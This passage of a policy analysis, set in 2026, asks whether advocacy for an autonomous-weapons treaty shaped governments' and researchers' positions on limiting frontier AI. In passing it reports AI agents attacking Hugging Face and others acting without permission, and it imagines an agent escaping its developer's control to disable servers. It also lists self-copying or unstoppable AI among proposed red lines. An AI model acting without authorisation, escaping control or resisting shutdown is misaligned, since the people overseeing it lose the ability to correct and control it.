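According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Dialogue's co-chairs found governments moving closer together in four areas: AI's promise for development, the gaps between rich and poor countries, human rights (especially the protection of children), and international cooperation. The list includes neither killer robots nor deceptive frontier models.

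Some participants had wanted more from the meeting. Global Partners Digital (2026) had urged the co-chairs beforehand to include red lines for AI in the official outcome. At a related gathering in Geneva, participants called for developers to be required to keep their systems controllable, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together*.

The Dialogue's mandate explains why killer robots are missing, but it doesn't explain why deception is also missing, since a purely civilian model can deceive its testers. A more likely reason for the second omission is that most of the 163 delegations came from countries that don't build frontier models and have more immediate needs, such as access to computing power.

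Other UN bodies returned to both subjects that autumn. The General Assembly's First Committee voted in October for negotiations on autonomous weapons, and the CCW adopted its weaker mandate in November, but both decisions came from processes under way long before the Dialogue. The scientific panel published a brief on frontier AI safety and the loss of human control shortly before world leaders met in New York in September.

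The next day, Bengio briefed a high-level Security Council meeting on the same danger, along with Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Altman said advanced AI must stay under meaningful human control, which is also the weapons campaign's standard. The Council was a better place than the Dialogue to connect the two issues because it can deal with military and civilian AI together, but the briefings did not commit governments to anything.

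Governments will have another chance to discuss frontier models when the second Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027. Its new co-chairs were still working on a roadmap in November, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggested that they use the panel's findings to structure it.

### Frontier AI gets a date

Guterres became more demanding about frontier AI in his last months in office. In his final address to the General Assembly, on 22 September 2026, he called for the "responsible pacing" of AI development, as Moyo (2026) reports in *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*. Although he didn't say what pace would be too fast, this was the closest he came to requesting a limit on development, because it concerned how fast companies build AI and not only what people do with it.

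He also wanted an international framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, and compared the task to the arrangements Cold War rivals made to avoid nuclear catastrophe. In the same address he said that "killer robots must have no place in our future".

On 23 November, at an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown, Guterres asked governments to develop the framework "within the next year", according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

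He addressed the Security Council the following day and again called for urgent negotiations on a binding weapons treaty. The CCW's review conference had removed the word "negotiate" from its mandate three days earlier.

The Secretary-General's weapons request still specified a legal form, but the original deadline was about to pass, and reports of the speech mention no new one. He also set a deadline for a "principles-based" framework on frontier AI but did not specify its legal form, so governments could meet the deadline with either a treaty with inspectors or a few pages of advice.

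The Secretary-General's Security Council speech did not propose a joint rule either. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports his warning that the line between civilian and military technology was blurring. Yet he wanted governments to use the panel and the Dialogue to agree on baselines for frontier models. Unless governments change the mandates of those two bodies, any framework they produce will probably exclude military models too.

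### Did repeating both demands help?

Attention to AI at the UN grew while Guterres was in office. At the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Guterres was one of the few who spoke about it in 2017. His supporters can also point to the panel and the Dialogue, which governments created after an advisory body he had set up recommended global governance of AI.

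But the more obvious reason for leaders to talk about AI in 2026 was that their citizens were using it. Guterres told the Dialogue that AI had reached a billion people in two years. His warnings may have shaped what some leaders said, but the arrival of capable models would probably have put AI on the agenda without him.

His influence on the weapons timetable is just as hard to isolate. The year 2026 gave campaigners a clear target, but the CCW's next review conference was due then, so governments would have faced a decision even without him.

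On the less favourable view, the Secretary-General's only concrete demand on AI that would have bound governments was for a weapons treaty, and his warnings about frontier models were only background to it. This is largely true of 2023 to mid-2026. Diplomats had spent years working out what a weapons treaty might contain, so he could ask them to finish it. Nobody at the UN had done comparable work on a treaty on frontier AI, and the scientific panel did not present its first report until July 2026.

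Some journalists also presented the whole debate as being about the weapons. The Express Tribune's report on Bridgetown, from the news agency AFP, described Guterres as increasingly vocal about AI safety to avoid a future with killer robots, although he asked there for a framework for AI risks in general. Johnson, writing for the UN's own news service in July, stated that killer robots were "already the norm" on the battlefield, which goes far beyond the evidence. Readers of such reports could easily conclude that a weapons treaty would deal with the main danger. This slightly supports the confinement account, but only as a description of how others reported Guterres.

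The Secretary-General's own requests fit the independence account better. They became more specific after AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 and after Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, called for slower development in September.

Guterres warned in September against a "race to the bottom on AI safety", citing the concerns of people working on the technology, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026). He did not cite the experience of the weapons talks.

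The discouragement account fits him badly, because he asked for more on frontier AI while the weapons treaty was stalling.

### No successor yet

Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026. By 4 December the Security Council had not agreed on a successor, so there was no one whose views on either subject could be compared with his. ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) reports that Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led the tenth straw poll with 11 of 15 members in favour. Two of the four against her were permanent members, which can veto a candidate. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight votes in favour and one permanent member against her.

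Two candidates outside the leading group mentioned AI when they addressed the General Assembly in August. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly holds dialogues with candidates for next secretary-general* (2026) reports that Olara Otunnu of Uganda promised to harness AI's opportunities and that the Ecuadorian diplomat Ivonne A-Baki promised to safeguard human dignity. In these remarks, neither took a position on a weapons treaty or on frontier models.

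Guterres said in Bridgetown that he would advise his successor that controlling AI properly was necessary for "humanity to maintain control of our world". Whoever takes over will not have to repeat his demands. Some diplomats think an under-secretary-general could run the UN as a caretaker if the Council remains divided. By then, the year that Guterres gave governments to develop the framework will already have begun.

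## Do the states that champion a weapons treaty also back limits on frontier AI?

Guterres could only ask for limits on frontier AI, because governments would have to agree to them. Most supporters of a weapons treaty have no well-known position on limiting AI development, even though they already accept that one use of AI needs binding international rules. The Holy See is the clearest exception. Several governments that resist the weapons treaty, including the United States and China, have been more involved in agreements on frontier models.

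Nearly every government has called for "safe" or "human-centred" AI, but this is not a limit on development, because a company could comply and keep training larger models. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a US-drafted resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI without a vote. About 60 signatories, including China and India, endorsed a similar statement at a summit in Paris in February 2025.

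### Twelve supporters of a weapons treaty

The table covers the seven countries that proposed a one-year negotiation in November 2026 and five other prominent supporters. The frontier agreements are the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and a statement by ministers at the Seoul AI summit of May 2024. Seoul hosted a separate summit on military AI that September.

| State | Weapons treaty | Frontier agreements | General calls for safe AI | Development limits |
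|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Austria** | Joined the 2026 proposal | Through the EU only | UN resolution, Paris statement | None known beyond EU law |
| **Belgium** | Joined the 2026 proposal | Through the EU only | UN resolution, Paris statement | None known beyond EU law |
| **Brazil** | Joined the 2026 proposal | Bletchley | UN resolution, Paris statement | None known |
| **Ireland** | Joined the 2026 proposal | Bletchley | UN resolution, Paris statement | None known beyond EU law |
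| **Mexico** | Joined the 2026 proposal | Seoul | UN resolution, Paris statement | None known |
| **New Zealand** | Joined the 2026 proposal | Seoul | UN resolution, Paris statement | None known |
| **Panama** | Joined the 2026 proposal | Neither | UN resolution | None known |
| **Costa Rica** | Hosted a regional conference in 2023 | Neither | UN resolution | None known |
| **Philippines** | Hosted a regional meeting in 2023 | Both | UN resolution | None known |
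| **Sierra Leone** | Hosted a regional conference in 2024 | Neither | UN resolution | None known |
| **Pakistan** | Called for a ban in 2013 | Neither | UN resolution | None known |
| **Holy See** | Supports a ban | Neither | Paris statement | Asked in 2023 for a binding treaty on AI development and use |

A state marked "None known" may still support limits on frontier AI. One of its ministers may have called for a pause in a speech that few people noticed, or its government may have said nothing but still vote for a limit if somebody proposes one.

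The closest any of these countries comes to a development limit is the EU AI Act, which places duties on developers of the most capable models. The Act applies in all 27 member countries, whatever their governments think about autonomous weapons, so it is not evidence that Austria, Belgium and Ireland applied a lesson from the weapons talks in Geneva to frontier AI.

Brazil has done as much as any of the twelve to move the weapons talks forward. Klare and Liang (2024) report in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* that its delegation wanted to explore "all avenues" when the expert group made little progress in August 2024. A year later Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the group's draft, according to Automated Decision Research. After the review conference its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained to the Associated Press that "technology is moving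 faster than diplomacy". He was speaking about weapons, though his point would also be a good argument for acting early on frontier AI.

Pakistan's reasons are more specific to its own security. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the conflict with India that May was the first in which one nuclear-armed state had used autonomous weapons against another. He may have meant loitering munitions, which a person can also steer to a target. Either way, a government that fears its neighbour's drones has a strong reason to want a weapons treaty but no particular reason to want a cap on frontier AI training runs.

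Costa Rica comes closest to fitting the pathway account among the states with no known position on development limits. It hosted Latin American and Caribbean governments for talks on autonomous weapons in 2023, and two years later it and Spain led the UN negotiations that created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Its experience with autonomous weapons may have helped it take on the later negotiations. But both bodies are only advisory, so even in this case the weapons work did not lead to a limit on frontier models.

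### Six governments that resist it

In 2024, Stop Killer Robots classed all six governments in the next table as either against a treaty or undecided, according to Klare and Liang. The governments' positions have since diverged.

| State | Weapons treaty | Frontier agreements | Changes in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Opposes binding measures | Both | Declined the Paris statement, then agreed to an AI incident channel with China |
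| **United Kingdom** | Opposed or undecided in 2024 | Both | Declined the Paris statement, but asked for formal controls on military AI |
| **China** | Ambiguous | Bletchley | Signed the Paris statement and agreed to the incident channel |
| **Russia** | Opposes binding measures | Neither | Had "negotiate" removed from the 2026 mandate |
| **India** | Opposed or undecided in 2024 | Both | Signed the Paris statement |
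| **Israel** | Opposes binding measures | Both | No change known |

Five of the six states that resisted the treaty signed at least one of the frontier agreements, compared with five of the twelve that supported it. In Seoul, ministers promised to work out when a model's risks would become severe, which might have led to a capability threshold, but the Paris statement nine months later contained no thresholds.

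The signatures don't show that the states resisting a weapons treaty care more about frontier AI, though. Britain chose the guests at Bletchley, so a missing signature may only mean that a government wasn't invited. The agreements were also voluntary, and the United States treated weapons in much the same way as frontier models. It signed a voluntary text on military AI in Seoul in September 2024 while resisting a weapons treaty, because it objected to binding international law.

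The American position then hardened on both subjects. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", as Klare reports. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that by the November 2026 review conference, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding weapons measures that about 100 countries wanted. Both changes most likely came from the new administration that took office in January 2025, so neither needs to have caused the other.

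Britain declined to sign the Paris statement, but at the same Security Council meeting its deputy prime minister, David Lammy, called for formal measures to control military uses of AI.

China has kept its options most open. Hiebert describes its position as strategically ambiguous, with on-and-off support for some kind of ban, while its army tries to automate almost every part of warfare. In a 2018 paper for the CCW, China described lethal autonomous weapons as impossible to switch off and able to learn and extend their own abilities beyond what people expected. Few real weapons would fit that description. It resembles what people fear from an uncontrolled frontier model, but its purpose in China's paper was to exclude ordinary autonomous weapons.

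### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

The two governments with the most advanced AI industries held their own talks on AI in the autumn of 2026. Only some of what officials said about them appears in a document both governments published.

| Claimed result | Where the claim comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits** | Both governments' lists, September | Written, in almost the same words |
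| **Channel for AI incidents** | Both governments' lists, September | Written, with no definition of an incident |
| **Deal on military crisis communication** | Both governments, September | A promise to conclude one, not specific to AI |
| **AI must stay under human control** | China's account of the November meeting | Xi's own call |
| **Some "joint guardrails" are needed** | Trump's remarks, November | Spoken, without details |
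| **Humans must be involved in military decisions** | US Treasury secretary on television, November | Spoken, with no joint text |

The September documents followed Xi's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their two passages on AI, which differ slightly. The White House text puts the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls it AI.

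Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. If a Chinese agent escaped its developer's control and began disabling American servers, for example, Beijing could use the channel to explain that the attack wasn't deliberate. But Berkowitz notes that nobody has said which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. Neither the channel nor the dialogue restricts how a company trains a model.

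When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, according to the Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. He also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026). *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that he also spoke of joint guardrails.

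The next day Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, went further, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should be involved in any military decision made with AI. In the same sentence he said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

These are two very different rules. If the first applied to every decision, the officer on the wooded road could not launch a munition that chooses which tank to attack. The second would allow the munition as long as a person had ordered the offensive it was part of, and most uses of autonomous weapons would meet that condition. Bessent seemed to settle on the second, narrower rule when he added that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

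*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, November 2026) reports that no written statement released after the meeting contained the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side had explained how it would work. By contrast, in November 2024 both governments put in writing Biden and Xi's commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. On the day of Bessent's interview, diplomats in Geneva were still arguing over the mandate on autonomous weapons, so the American government had a suitable text available if it wanted to make human control an obligation.

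The weapons talks seem to have had little influence on the written results, which followed weeks of alarm about frontier models. The researcher Jacob Coxon's public resignation from Anthropic and several cases of AI agents acting without permission had set off that alarm. Both governments had at first dismissed the idea of restricting AI development. Trump called fears of human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States. The two governments then agreed to exchange information, but the agreement did not commit either of them to slowing down. This sequence supports the independence account.

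### The Holy See

The Holy See, the government of the Catholic Church, is a useful test because it has almost no army and no AI industry. It has little to lose from the positions it takes, so they probably reflect its beliefs. If concern about autonomous weapons tends to lead to concern about advanced AI, that pattern should appear in the Holy See's positions.

Vatican diplomats objected to autonomous weapons at the first CCW meeting on the subject in 2014. In his World Day of Peace message of December 2023, Pope Francis called research on the weapons a grave ethical concern and asked governments for a binding treaty on "the development and use of artificial intelligence in its many forms". That request is broader than any the other eleven governments are known to have made. But Francis named no threshold, licence or pause, so a treaty with only mild duties for developers could have satisfied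 him.

The Vatican connected the two dangers more directly in *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note of January 2025. It describes machines capable of large-scale destruction as a small step from machines that kill with precision, and cites researchers who fear for humanity's survival. That resembles Aguirre's case for caring about the weapons, but the danger in this passage is still a more destructive weapon.

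Pope Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in May 2025, devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI, according to Newsweek's *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching* (November 2026). An encyclical is among the most important documents a pope issues, so the choice shows how much the subject matters to him. On weapons, the Associated Press counts him among those who have presented the issue as existential and urged quick action.

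Pope Leo told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News, October 2026). He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. He also said that many of the right principles were already known, and that the world now needed institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice.

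Leo's rule on human oversight applies equally to soldiers, judges and perhaps doctors, and Jones made a similar argument on behalf of FLI in 2020. The rule limits which decisions people may leave to AI but doesn't restrict how companies train models. His call for institutions could lead to limits on AI development, depending on what governments asked those institutions to do.

The order of events fits the pathway account, because the Holy See took up the issue of autonomous weapons about nine years before Francis asked for a general treaty on AI. But a shared cause explains it at least as well. Two days after his election, Leo told the cardinals that AI was part of another industrial revolution, with new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour. Catholic teaching on those subjects dates from the nineteenth century, and the Vatican could have applied it to AI without discussing autonomous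 weapons. The Holy See's example does show that the argument from dignity can extend beyond war, which is harder for the argument from indiscriminate harm.

### Why the two groups differ

A government's position on weapons may not carry over to frontier AI, partly because different people handle the two subjects. Disarmament diplomats negotiate on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Britain's science and technology department organised the Bletchley summit, and the American speaker on AI governance at the Security Council was a science adviser. The US–Chinese talks on AI took place during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials discussed early warnings of AI threats. A disarmament ambassador convinced that frontier models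 were dangerous would have no authority to offer a limit on data centres.

This can't be the whole explanation, because presidents and prime ministers can overrule their ministries. Trump's government has opposed binding international rules on both subjects, whichever department spoke for it.

Where AI companies are based explains more about the states that resist. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Any serious agreement on frontier AI needs the American, Chinese and British governments, which have the most to lose from a strict one. None of the twelve supporters is home to a frontier developer. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of several large AI companies, but they train their main models elsewhere.

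By that reasoning, though, the twelve should find development limits easy to support. They don't build frontier models, just as most of them don't build advanced autonomous weapons, so a limit would mainly restrict others.

Poorer countries have reason to treat a weapons treaty differently from limits on frontier AI, because they want to use the models. A treaty on autonomous weapons would not take anything useful away from a hospital in Freetown, but a long pause in training might delay a better diagnostic tool, and it could preserve the lead of the companies that already have the largest models. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion fund to develop AI on the continent. In March 2026, many of the same governments backed negotiations on weapons in a joint statement by the African Group, which is consistent with wanting more AI for other purposes.

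States that disagree about autonomous weapons can share this interest. Brazil opposes Russia on the weapons but could agree with it about access to AI. In July 2025 Brazil hosted a summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, India and Russia. The group's statement on AI governance emphasised development, fair access and a central role for the UN.

Access is a poor explanation for the position of Austria or New Zealand, since both can afford the models. A simpler explanation is that nobody has given them a detailed proposal to support. A government can endorse the latest draft on autonomous weapons in a sentence, but to ask for a limit on frontier AI it would have to decide for itself what to measure, where to set the threshold and who would inspect the data centres.

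### How much eighteen governments can show

The comparison covers too few governments to establish a cause. Ten of the eighteen signed a frontier agreement. If those ten had been chosen at random, they would have included at least five of the six resisters about 12% of the time. Counting Austria and Belgium as signatories because the EU signed raises that figure to about 31%. The eighteen governments are also the most outspoken on each side rather than a random sample, so even a much clearer pattern might not hold for the other 170 or so.

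The comparison counts against a strong version of the pathway account, in which supporting a weapons treaty usually leads a government to demand limits on frontier AI. If that were common, there should be several well-known examples among the most committed supporters after more than a decade of talks. The Holy See is at most one example, and it had other reasons for wanting limits on frontier AI.

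The confinement and independence accounts are much harder to tell apart, because both predict governments that care about weapons and ask for little on frontier AI. The best evidence for confinement would be a government that considered asking for a development limit but decided against it because the Geneva talks were already dealing with AI. No such case has come to light, but governments seldom publish the proposals they abandon.

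## Did researchers' letters and pledges carry over from weapons to frontier AI?

AI researchers have been more willing than governments to support both causes. From 2015 to 2018, thousands of them signed letters or a pledge against autonomous weapons. Since 2023, many have signed statements about frontier AI, some of which call for limits on its development. FLI organised or hosted six of the eight main documents.

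| Document | Organiser | Signatories | Addressed to | Request | Did signers bind themselves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weapons letter, July 2015** | Two AI professors, with FLI | 34,378 researchers and others | Nobody by name, but meant for the UN talks | Ban offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control | No |
| **Founders' letter, August 2017** | One of the same professors, with FLI as host | 116 founders of AI and robotics companies | CCW parties | Find a way to protect people from the weapons | No, but they offered technical advice |
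| **Weapons pledge, July 2018** | FLI | 5,218 people and organisations | Governments and other companies | Strong international norms and laws | Yes |
| **Pause letter, March 2023** | FLI | 31,810 people | AI labs, then governments | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | No |
| **Extinction statement, May 2023** | Center for AI Safety | More than 350 at release | Nobody by name | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | No |
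| **Red lines call, September 2025** | French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society | More than 300 people and 90 organisations | Governments | Agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 | No |
| **Superintelligence statement, October 2025** | FLI | Tens of thousands | Nobody by name | Prohibit the development of superintelligence, with conditions for lifting the ban | No |
| **Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026** | FLI and a coalition | 908 people and 313 organisations | Nobody by name | 33 principles, including the same prohibition | No |

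Some of these counts are rough. The website of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* has shown 71,390 signatures, while the institute's index of letters has shown 134,015 for the same statement.

### From a weapons ban to a ban on superintelligence

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had the idea for the 2015 letter, according to GBH (2015). He and Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Australia, announced it at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) warned that if one major power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, an arms race would follow, and that the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" because they need no rare materials.

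The signers also wanted to protect their own field. They compared themselves to chemists and biologists, most of whom don't want to build weapons, and feared that autonomous weapons would turn the public against AI in general. So a researcher could have signed the letter hoping to keep civilian AI free of restrictions, which is nearly the opposite of wanting limits on frontier models.

Two years later, a group of company founders wrote to the CCW, including Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), they acknowledged that others might repurpose their technology for weapons, but they didn't explicitly ask for a ban. The press release explicitly called for one, as Fortune (2017) noticed, so some founders may have agreed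 to less than the headlines suggested.

Signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) promised not to take part in developing, making, trading or using such weapons, and not to support anyone who did. The institute's announcement described the pledge as the first "concrete action" by AI leaders against these weapons.

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* appeared on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Its signers asked for a public and verifiable pause in development, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. They also asked governments to track large concentrations of computing power.

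Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", Fortune (2023) reported in May. By then he had signed the extinction statement, a single sentence that ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war without specifying any measures to address it.

The 2025 superintelligence statement is the strictest of the eight documents. Its signers want developing superintelligence prohibited until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) includes the same demand among its 33 principles, which also cover jobs, children and monopolies. But its signers agree only with "the spirit" of the principles.

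### Who signed both kinds of document?

Nobody appears to have published a count of people who signed both a weapons document and one on frontier AI. Lists of famous signatories are a poor substitute for a count, because organisers seek out famous people and journalists report their signatures. The lists can still show where particular people stopped signing. In the table, a dash means no confirmed signature.

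| Document | Russell | Bengio | Musk | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2015 weapons letter** | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| **2017 founders' letter** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **2018 weapons pledge** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **2023 pause letter** | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| **2023 extinction statement** | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| **2025 red lines call** | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| **2025 superintelligence statement** | Yes | Yes | – | – |
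| **2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration** | Yes | Yes | – | – |

Max Tegmark's record is much like Russell's, except that he often organised the documents he signed. Less famous people also signed letters on both weapons and frontier AI. Peter Stone, a roboticist at the University of Texas, signed the founders' letter on weapons, and *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023) lists him as a signatory of the pause letter.

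Hassabis supported all three weapons documents, but the only frontier document he is known to have signed makes no specific demand. A weapons ban would have affected DeepMind little, while a pause would have stopped its main work. That may not be his reason for not backing a pause, since he could also think it would do no good. Musk signed the pause letter, but Fortune (2023) reported in July that he had started his own AI company, xAI.

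Suleyman is an exception among company executives because he signed the Pro-Human declaration, which includes a prohibition on superintelligence. But he had already announced a team at Microsoft in November 2025 to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence", so he presumably reads the prohibition loosely.

### Which concern came first?

The organisers were worried about advanced AI before they took up the issue of autonomous weapons. FLI published a general letter on AI safety in January 2015, six months before the letter on weapons. According to the blog post *AI Weapons* (2015), the success of the first letter inspired the second.

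Five early signers of the weapons letter were already involved with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which studies threats to humanity's survival, including advanced AI. CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) names two of its founders and three of its advisers among the signers. The advisers were Russell, Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking.

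Hinton and Bengio are better examples of researchers whose concern about weapons may have led to their concern about frontier AI. Both signed the founders' letter in 2017, years before they became known for warning that people might lose control of AI. But both have said that the abilities of recent language models changed their minds, and neither has given the weapons debate as the main reason.

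Angela Kane, who was the UN's disarmament chief when the CCW talks on autonomous weapons began, also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which warns of extinction from AI. So did Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who argues that autonomous weapons might one day behave better than soldiers, so people can evidently fear extinction from AI without wanting to ban autonomous weapons.

### Borrowed words

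Three of the weapons campaign's ideas reappear in the frontier documents, though two of them changed along the way.

The signers of all three weapons documents feared an arms race between countries. In the pause letter, the race is between companies developing systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". The Pro-Human declaration opposes a race to superintelligence and a "race to replace" people. The idea of a race is much older than the weapons campaign, and writers on AGI had used it for years, so its use in the later documents is weak evidence that the campaign influenced them.

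"Meaningful human control" is a more distinctive phrase. Article 36 proposed it for weapons, and Sauer's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016) describes how diplomats in Geneva came to repeat it almost like a mantra. The 2015 letter, the red lines call and the Pro-Human declaration all use it. In the declaration, it means that people can understand, guide, forbid and override any AI system, whether or not the system uses force. The repeated phrase is good evidence that the wording carried over. But controlling a frontier model might require stopping every copy of it, while an officer can exercise control over a weapon by calling off one attack.

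The comparisons with earlier treaties changed the most. In 2015 the signers cited the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and blinding lasers. The pause letter's examples of technologies that society has held back are human cloning, changes to inherited human genes, eugenics and research that makes viruses more dangerous. These examples suit a limit on development better because people object to the work itself, even for peaceful purposes.

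The closest match in wording is between two statements on frontier AI. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety wanted to create "common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who took severe AI risks seriously. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute used the same words about people who oppose a rush to superintelligence. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety described the 2025 statement as building on earlier letters about AI risks, including its own 2023 statement.

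### Autonomous weapons on the list of red lines

The red lines call comes closest to joining the two demands. Its website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, gives examples of what governments might prohibit. One is the use of weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear accountability. Others concern development, such as building AI that can copy itself without permission or that nobody can shut down. The organisers seem to have had weapons in mind from the start, because an explainer the OECD published around the launch already listed them.

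But the connection is loose. The short text that people signed doesn't mention autonomous weapons, and the organisers say they endorse no particular red line. A government could agree to the ban on autonomous weapons and reject every development limit on the list, or the reverse. The organisers do report that autonomous weapons came up at all six workshops they held in the first six months, along with loss of control, cyberattacks and three other dangers.

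FLI had already addressed both subjects in the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a conference it held in 2017. The principles include avoiding an arms race in autonomous weapons and applying strict safety measures to AI that can improve itself. The pause letter cites the Asilomar principles, but not the one about weapons.

The organisers of the red lines call also borrowed an argument from humanitarian disarmament. Among eight precedents, they cite the landmine treaty as proof that middle powers and civil society can create binding rules without the largest military powers. Countries that join the landmine treaty can clear their own minefields even if the United States and China stay out. This approach would be much harder with frontier AI, because a limit on training without those two countries would leave out most of the leading developers.

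The 2026 deadline may also have been borrowed from the weapons campaign. Guterres and the ICRC jointly appealed for a weapons treaty by 2026 and mentioned "clear international red lines", according to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*. Two years later, the organisers of the AI call used the same phrase and year. However, they explain the date by how fast AI is improving, and diplomats use "red lines" about many subjects.

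Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and Article 36, the main organisations in the autonomous weapons campaign, are not on the call's list of supporting organisations, although Peace Movement Aotearoa, a New Zealand peace group, is.

The principles in the Pro-Human declaration would forbid AI designed to control weapons of mass destruction, but FLI left out smaller autonomous weapons. It may have wanted to avoid the subject in a text meant to unite American conservatives and progressives. FLI was still interested in the issue, since Løvold reported that Tegmark called the outcome of the Geneva conference that November an "empty agreement".

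In July 2026, Nobel laureates meeting at the Vatican issued a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). It connects AI with the campaign over nuclear weapons, which is older than the one over autonomous weapons.

### Did the signatures cost anything?

Signing a letter takes little effort, and hardly anyone checks what the signers do next. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) summarises further complaints from critics of the 2023 letters, including that some signers wanted regulation that would keep competitors out, and that talk of extinction distracted from harm AI was already doing. Meredith Whittaker, who heads the messaging service Signal, was among those who pointed out that some prominent signers ran AI companies and could have paused on their own. She later endorsed the Pro-Human declaration, according to *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human"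 Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026).

FLI's most demanding method, the pledge, did not carry over from weapons to frontier AI. Only the 2018 weapons pledge committed its signers to anything, and most of them had no plans to build weapons. The equivalent for frontier AI would have been a promise not to work on any model more powerful than GPT-4. None of the five frontier documents contains such a promise. Nobody asked for one, probably because many researchers would have lost their jobs by making it.

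Supporters can reply that a signature is informative even if signing takes little effort. Before 2023, a government minister might have assumed that only eccentrics feared extinction from AI. The Center for AI Safety said it wanted to make such fears easier to voice, and they are hard to dismiss as eccentric once Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading labs have signed. Executives also have a commercial reason not to tell customers that their product might cause human extinction, though critics would answer that the warning makes the product sound powerful.

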